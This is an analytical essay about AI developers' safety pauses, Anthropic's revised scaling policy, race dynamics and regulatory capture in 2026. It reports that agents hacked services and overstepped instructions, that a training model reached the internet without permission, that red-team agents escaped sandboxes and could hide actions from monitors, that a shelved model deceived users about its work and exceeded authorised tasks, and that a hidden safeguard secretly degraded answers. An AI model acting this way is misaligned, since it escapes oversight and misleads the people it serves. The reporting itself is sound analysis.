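OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. It said it did this because of the attack and because early tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules on which safeguards dangerous abilities require, calls this level of skill Critical.

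Although Astra had no part in the attack, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing the model's development. A White House official confirmed to Axios that the company had voluntarily told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing its own models over hacking. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April for a similar reason, but kept using it internally.

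On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and declared its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI said Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a test modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

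These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and marked the tests itself. After July it also knew which behaviour it needed to train out, and a model that no longer repeats one famous mistake may still make others. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips, in the company's largest training run so far. OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

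### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September a research model in training accessed the internet without permission and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown that staff expected didn't happen, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). In August OpenAI had told its teams to stop an agent if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts. If that rule applied here, the run took about five times as long to stop as it allowed.

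OpenAI responded by pausing all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any internal use in which they could operate tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that it would not resume training the model involved. The pause apparently began on 20 September, the day of the chatbot incident, because OpenAI later said that it resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, a figure quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, five days after it apparently began and hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites during the summer. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026),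 links the pause to that disclosure, but the dates suggest that OpenAI was responding to the chatbot incident.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. It said it had found no easy escape route that an agent could also have hidden from its monitors. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits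 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

While training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched that month. Internal tests showed that the new version deceived users more often about what it had done and went beyond the tasks they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

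The fault was closely related to an improvement OpenAI wanted. It had been trying to stop its models from giving up on tasks too early, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at this, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle finishes more work, but it is also more likely to treat a refusal of permission as another obstacle. At the start of September, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model yet, particularly at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the next version had lost some of that improvement, which suggests that such gains are easy to undo when developers train for persistence.

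### What OpenAI kept releasing

The pauses covered much less than their headlines implied. The table combines them with the dates in the list of releases on OpenAI's website.

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release; its largest planned run until 28 August | GPT-5.6 (9 July, before the attack) |
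| 3 September | Full access to Astra's hacking abilities | GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) |
| October | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users (7 October), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) |
| November | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) |

OpenAI released three models during the 11 days of its strictest pause. This was consistent with what it had said, since it had paused work on its most capable models and these were smaller ones it had already trained. But the releases softened the loss of the shelved flagship by giving customers who had been waiting for it something else to buy. The day after news of the shelving broke, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol and advertised it as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

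OpenAI's customers then waited until 17 November for a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so the new flagship came between 17 and 47 days late. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that by OpenAI's own account it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI may not have lost its work on the shelved model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying system and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

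The other costs are harder to measure. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has published no figure and had reason to emphasize the sacrifice. The large training run was paused until 28 August, or for about five weeks if OpenAI stopped it in late July with the rest. OpenAI permanently abandoned the model that consulted the chatbot. The monitoring will probably cost more than any of the pauses because it will continue for as long as OpenAI trains models of this strength.

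### Restraint or repair

The pauses were voluntary in the narrow sense that no law required them, but OpenAI was under outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from launching new models without external safety checks. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. President Trump pushed the other way, saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

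The August pause followed damage to other companies, and this weakens it as evidence of conscience. A business that cared only about profit would also stop to repair its systems after its agents had hacked five services, since a repeat would bring lawsuits and frighten customers. Suppose such a business would pause 90% of the time and a conscientious one always would. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that OpenAI is conscientious at only about 53%. (The figures are invented, but any plausible ones lie close together.)

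Altman's remarks also changed. In an interview that Tech Brew summarised in April, he had told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". In August he told the journalist Alex Heath, in an exchange thezvi quotes, that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. He may have changed his mind because of the attack, because of what he was seeing in the new models, or because the question had become embarrassing.

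Some of OpenAI's decisions don't fit the theory that it acts only after harm. It took a misaligned internal model offline until it had built new safeguards, a decision that *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* praised despite its alarmed tone. It later slowed Astra because of test results, before that model had hurt anyone. OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, but following an inconvenient rule is still some evidence of good faith, particularly at a company that people had accused of ignoring a promise about computing power.

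OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either pause that competition doesn't always win. The model was close to release, and customers hadn't used it yet, so they hadn't complained about it. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin. OpenAI had also slowed down in August while a rival was hurrying, to judge by the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But David Sacks's argument about reliability applies fully here. A business doesn't want an agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission, and after the summer's incidents OpenAI might have lost more customers by releasing a flagship with those faults than by releasing one late. The decision would be stronger evidence if the faults had been ones that buyers couldn't notice.

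The evidence from 2023 to 2025 and the evidence from 2026 may both be sound. In the earlier years OpenAI's safety staff asked for chips and testing time to deal with dangers that had not yet harmed the company, and by most accounts they didn't get what they asked for. By August 2026 an attack had harmed both a victim and OpenAI, and the company found the computing power for monitoring. This pattern fits the claim about market pressure better than the claim about fear, because a company governed by fear of catastrophe would have funded the monitoring before the attack. It also means that OpenAI's caution may weaken as the memory of the attack fades. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

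By late November OpenAI was offering paying subscribers a model with Critical hacking ability in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It said the model's safeguards matched those of GPT-6.2 Astra. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* adds that OpenAI rated this model High for its ability to help improve AI systems. Finding out what customers gained from the delay would require testing whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its instructions better than GPT-6.1 Astra did. Outsiders can't easily do that, because OpenAI never released the model that failed.

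## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic tried to decide in advance when it would pause, whereas OpenAI mostly decided to pause after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lists the safeguards required for models at each level of ability. From September 2023 it also included a pledge to stop training or delay a release if the safeguards weren't good enough. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the pledge, arguing that one company's pause could make the world less safe if its rivals carried on.

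### What the pledge required

The first version of the policy used safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Anthropic (2023) put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The procedure had four steps:

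1. Test the model every three months, and each time its effective compute has grown fourfold. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.)
2. If a test gives a warning and the next level's safeguards are ready, switch them on and continue.
3. If they aren't ready, stop training and find out whether the test was too cautious.
4. If the model really is close to the next level, don't resume until the safeguards exist. If it has already passed that level, lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

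Anthropic meant the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. A model that fell just short of a warning at one test would therefore have at most two thirds of that compute by the next test. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic said in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat other companies' dangerous models as a justification for making its own dangerous. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In that case, it said it would consult governments and explain itself publicly.

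Some later accounts make this promise sound weaker than it was. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, says the pause was only "implicit" and that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. The word "implicitly" comes from Anthropic's announcement of the policy, but the policy itself contains an explicit commitment. Its footnote on competitors is also evidence against the claim that Anthropic reserved that right.

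### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

| Version | Date | Change that matters most for the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause whenever safeguards fall behind, whatever rivals do |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The pledge stays, but a general argument that a model is far enough from danger replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance |
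| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The pledge goes, and promises that depend on competitors replace it |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An independent trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
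| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for automated research |

Version 2.0 also added a footnote reversing the one from 2023. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. So competitors' conduct had become a possible excuse for weaker safeguards 16 months before version 3.0, although the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

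Anthropic loosened its level 3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first used level 3 safeguards. It said the main danger was large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them, not an employee stealing it. The explanation is plausible, but a company that relaxes a standard just as the standard starts to apply can't expect outsiders to take its word for the reason.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and Risk Reports every three to six months on the dangers of its models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other companies already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees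 have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its board.

The rest of the pause pledge is now in an appendix. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
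- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if it must.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that people who fear a race worry about most. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the list. It also clarifies that a model would not count as highly capable if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slowed the work enough to keep overall progress steady.

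### Kaplan's reason and the company's defence

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic gave Business Insider a similar explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

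Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in its longer defence. First, tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that it was high either. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

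These reasons don't all support dropping the pledge. When tests were ambiguous, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards, so ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies but didn't stop Anthropic from keeping its own promise. The pledge required a pause precisely when a necessary safeguard couldn't be built, though if building it was impossible, the pause might have lasted for years. Anthropic finds a long pause unacceptable mainly because its competitors would use the time, so its technical reason depends on Kaplan's commercial one.

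Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate policies of this kind, gave a better reason. He said the old commitments put pressure on staff to understate models' capabilities in internal assessments. This is plausible, because if finding a model dangerous stops a training run worth billions of dollars, everyone involved has a motive to understate the danger. A company that can go ahead despite a danger may describe it more honestly, but admitting the danger no longer forces the company to stop.

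In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, editor Shakeel Hashim accepts that Anthropic's reasoning makes sense on its own terms, but objects to its statement that it "cannot" commit itself alone. He says "will not" is more accurate, and he's right about the word, since nothing prevents a company from stopping. Hashim thinks the principle that developers shouldn't build what they can't confidently make safe is now dead, and hopes that its failure will at least strengthen the case for laws. Kaplan told him that Anthropic would lose its credibility on risk if it stopped training frontier models while others went ahead. That is debatable, since Geoffrey Hinton gained credibility by leaving Google.

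Other critics minded the broken promise more than the new policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change, recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. People may have joined Anthropic, or defended it, on that understanding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, but he credits it for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking them later.

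GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in between. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, because without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after looking more closely at the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, though it noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

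Publishing more information can lead to quick changes. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page report on its testing. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, researchers found a paragraph within hours that described a hidden safeguard. The safeguard made the model give worse answers, without telling the user, if someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival's frontier system. About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. Readers can also object only to what the company publishes. Since July, Anthropic has only had to share the completely unredacted Risk Reports with 200 of its employees, though it previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

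### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

Google DeepMind and OpenAI published conditions of this kind before Anthropic did. OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months after Google DeepMind included a similar one in its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | What it may do | Condition | Limits it set itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safeguard requirements | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective |
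| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its adoption of its own rules depend on others | Other developers don't adopt similar rules | No comparable procedure |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue without the safeguards it recommends to the industry | It lacks a clear lead, and lacks strong evidence that all rivals are careful | Publish its reasoning, with approval from the board and trust if rivals' risks play a major role |

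The important difference between the two policies arises when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has strong evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it is free to go ahead. On paper, OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter, although OpenAI alone decides whether its conditions are met. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, which gave it an opportunity to drop or widen the clause.

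OpenAI's charter contains an older promise that depends on rivals in the opposite way. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI again decides which projects qualify. No company has yet invited a competitor to rely on such a promise, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI's investors accepting one.

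### Two developers who can pause or race

A simple game theory model shows why such conditions appeal to companies. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and developers can end up in it without being reckless or greedy.

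The game changes if the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2. This could happen because a law fines anyone who goes ahead without safeguards, because customers avoid careless companies, or because a developer comes to believe that racing would probably end in a disaster that hurt it too. A now does better by pausing if B pauses, getting 3 instead of 2, but should still race if B races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

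In the second game, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. If that probability is $p$, pausing is worth $3p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Pausing is better when

$$3p > 1 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A developer should pause if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause, and race if it thinks the chance is only 40%. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no amount of trust is enough to justify pausing, because the more certain a developer is that its rival will pause, the more it expects to gain by racing.

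### Why a promise needs inspection

A conditional pledge, "I will pause if you do", seems to solve the first game, because it removes the option of racing alone. If both developers keep the pledge, they can only end up with 3 each or 1 each. But it fails if B can announce a pause and go on training in secret. Suppose A has a chance $q$ of catching B in time, in which case A races too and both get 1. If A doesn't catch it, B gets 4. Cheating is then worth

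$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 4 = 4 - 3q,$$

which is less than the 3 that B gets by keeping its word only if $q$ is more than one third. With a 20% chance of detection B expects 3.4 from cheating, and with a 60% chance it expects 2.2. Inspection needn't be perfect, but it has to be good enough, and the necessary chance of detection goes up with the prize for winning alone.

Promises help less than they seem to in the second game, even though neither developer wants to race against a rival that pauses. A developer that intends to race gets 2 if its rival pauses and only 1 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise a pause it doesn't intend. The rival knows this, so it needs to check for itself whether the developer is pausing.

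AI companies can see little of one another's training. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025, but a test of a model doesn't reveal whether its developer is training a more powerful one. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, the public apparently learned of it only five days later. Anthropic also requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If it had five such competitors, and an 80% chance of getting good evidence from each independently, it would have evidence about all of them only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. (The figures are invented.)

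Competition law may make a joint promise even harder. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American regulators might treat an agreement to pause as competitors conspiring to restrict output. He argues that even if that fear is unfounded, the possibility of a case may deter companies from cooperating. Anthropic asked the government for guidance on this in 2024. Companies share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, but the public knows very little about how this works.

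### Which game the companies think they are in

Anthropic calls its situation a "collective action problem", a term that Amanda Askell and colleagues applied to AI safety in 2019. They defined it, in a passage Felstead quotes, as a situation where everyone would be better off cooperating but each "believes it is in their interest to defect". The first game fits this definition. The developers' employees described much the same problem in their open letter of July 2026.

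However, Anthropic's stated aims fit the second game better. A company that mainly wanted AI to go safely would rather everyone were careful than race ahead alone, so it would put the lone racer's payoff below 3. Anthropic also says it will delay if all its competitors are careful, as a player in the second game would. In its account, the terrible outcome is pausing alone, with its payoff of 0, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. A company that cares about safety and one that cares about winning can therefore both race against a careless rival. Outsiders can't tell them apart from this, because the two would act differently only if the rival visibly stopped.

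David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg think the market already rewards caution. On that view, unlike in either game, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rivals do, so nobody needs pledges. That seems plausible only for faults that customers notice.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices?

Dario Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the "race to the top". In his account, a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and its rivals copy them to avoid losing staff, customers or public favour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that a race to the bottom is "very real" but considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

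Rivals certainly adopted similar practices after Anthropic did, though the list includes one that Anthropic doesn't mention.

| Practice | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| A published policy on dangerous abilities | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
| Filters that block help with biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI, including for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
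| A clause allowing weaker safeguards because of rivals | October 2024 | Google DeepMind in February 2025, OpenAI in April 2025 |

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI but less so for Google DeepMind, which took eight months. But Anthropic credited the idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and every developer could read their proposal. Governments were also pressing for such policies. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before another summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written their policies without Anthropic, though perhaps later and with less detail.

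The biological filters are somewhat better evidence that competition spreads safety measures, because Anthropic had built a working system and published how it worked. But OpenAI's own framework already required strong safeguards for models with dangerous biological abilities, and by the summer of 2025 its models were approaching that level. OpenAI may therefore have copied the method to meet its own requirement, not because of competitive pressure. Since then, governments in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require published safety frameworks. Anthropic counts these laws as a success of its policy, but they don't show that competition would have led companies to publish frameworks without a legal requirement.

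If imitation explains the first two rows of the table, it could equally explain the third, because a company that sets an example can't choose which parts others follow. Within about six months of Anthropic's footnote, both of its main rivals had published their own exceptions. GovAI worries that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse in the same way.

Amodei's evidence about staff is more direct. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Amodei presumably knows what his recruits tell him, but he doesn't name a single practice, company or date. Companies can also become more interested in a practice without adopting it. And since he asks recruits to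 mention X, rivals would hear about it even from people who came mainly for the money.

The best-known case is discouraging. OpenAI's board formed a safety committee in May 2024, the same month Jan Leike publicly resigned, but within a year OpenAI's testers were complaining that they had too little time. One case can't refute a general tendency, and OpenAI might have cut testing further without the embarrassment of the resignation. A proper test would compare companies that lost many recruits to Anthropic over a particular practice with companies that lost few, and check which adopted the practice first. This would require records of rejected job offers, which the companies hold.

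*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers and investors reward only the safety they can see. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract, but the refusal made it famous for its principles, and its business kept growing. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, had cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, and investors showed no sign of caring. If this pattern is general, a race to the top should work for publicized refusals and for filters that customers can test, but it should work badly for a decision not to start a training run, which is what the pause pledge was about.

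### Pressure, realism or both

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic weakened its policy step by step as its value rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that any change to the policy, in either direction, would have coincided with a higher valuation. For example, the company was also more valuable than ever when it gave the trust more power over outside reviews in April 2026.

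Statements by Anthropic's leaders are better evidence. On 13 February, eleven days before version 3.0, Amodei said on a podcast that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (quoted by Savine in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*). He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pressure, since such pressure makes his company's promises look less reliable. Together with Kaplan's explanation and the company's statement about "heightened competition", his remarks leave little doubt that market pressure contributed to the change.

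The timing doesn't quite fit the simplest version of that claim, in which a company lowers its standards because a rival has moved ahead. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models that same month and was probably ahead of its rivals, at least in computer security. Perhaps it dropped the pledge because it now had a model that might soon have triggered the pledge. Or perhaps, as it says, it wanted to change the rules before they applied rather than in the middle of a crisis. The second explanation is more honourable, but in both, the company expected its promise to become hard to keep and withdrew it before that happened.

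The change was also realistic. If Anthropic would not have stopped for years while its rivals continued, the pledge was giving employees, customers and legislators false confidence, and they are better off knowing. The company also remained willing to hold back in some cases. Six weeks after version 3.0 it withheld Mythos from general release, and in November it delayed a training run. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and said in a footnote that they would be no excuse. The change corrected its forecast of how it would behave under competitive pressure, and was realistic only because that pressure was strong.

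## AI safety laws and the charge of regulatory capture

When Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, it argued that one company couldn't hold back alone while its rivals carried on. A law can bind every developer, but the developers help to write it. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they govern. Some critics who see capture in AI say large developers want strict rules that keep out small competitors, while others say they want weak rules or none.

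### What capture would look like in a bill

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call a policy regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. A law that serves the public interest isn't capture, even if a company lobbied for it. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms support strict rules because newcomers can't meet them. Newer research also counts lobbying to weaken rules as capture.

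*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, explains why AI is especially prone to capture. The technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more about it than officials do. Officials who recognise that they know less ask the firms for advice.

A bill's text can't reveal anyone's motives, but it does show who would benefit. Four features would support a charge of capture:

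- Fixed costs that small firms can't bear. If an annual audit costs $2 million (an invented figure), it takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% of the revenue of one with $10 million.
- Thresholds that catch a company's rivals and spare the company itself.
- Licences, which let officials decide who may compete.
- Federal law that removes stricter state law, which lawyers call preemption.

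High fixed costs, thresholds that favour some companies, and licences would support the theory that developers want strict rules, while preemption would support the opposing theory that they want weak ones.

### SB 1047 in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

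The bill's fixed costs would have been small relative to the cost of the models it covered. A $2 million audit would have added at most 2%. A model also had to pass both the computing and cost thresholds, so cheaper computing would not have brought small firms under the bill. Once a developer could perform $10^{26}$ operations for $50 million, a model of that size would no longer have been covered. The bill would also have created a public computing cluster for startups and researchers, which counts against the idea that it was meant to shut them out. It required a statement that the developer had taken reasonable care, rather than a licence.

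The thresholds were the same for open and closed models, but the duties would have been harder to meet for open ones. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models and can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The bill also covered modified versions of a model, which counted as new covered models only if someone had spent more than $10 million on the changes. A startup that spent less than that on modifying Llama would have had no duties under the bill, but it might have lost its supplier if Meta had stopped releasing models. Opponents including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, made arguments of this kind, and Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty in response. This is the best argument that SB 1047 was anti-competitive, though the supplier it would have burdened was one of the largest companies in the world.

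OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic declined to support the first version and asked for changes, including removing a proposed state agency and narrowing the state's powers to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of these changes, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a smaller developer at the time, supported the bill.

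If strict rules protect large developers, three of these four companies misjudged their own interests. Anthropic fits the theory slightly better, but a company that wanted a barrier against competitors is unlikely to have asked the state to lower it first. Large developers might still have liked the barrier but feared lawsuits more, in which case the bill would have done them more harm than good.

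Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, which is almost the opposite of the capture charge.

### The later state laws

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires less of developers than SB 1047 did. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that the largest developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 15 days, and that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before it passed, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. AINews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser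 who had opposed SB 1047, praised the bill's "respect for technical reality". Two technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for its endorsement that bear on capture. It welcomed the exemptions for startups, and it argued that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety disclosures. A sceptic could see self-interest in the second reason, because Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires and so had to change less than any rival that published less. A former congressional staffer described this tactic to Wei and colleagues, saying that a large company turns its existing practice into law so that its competitors have to match it. In this case, though, the competitors that had to catch up were other very large companies.

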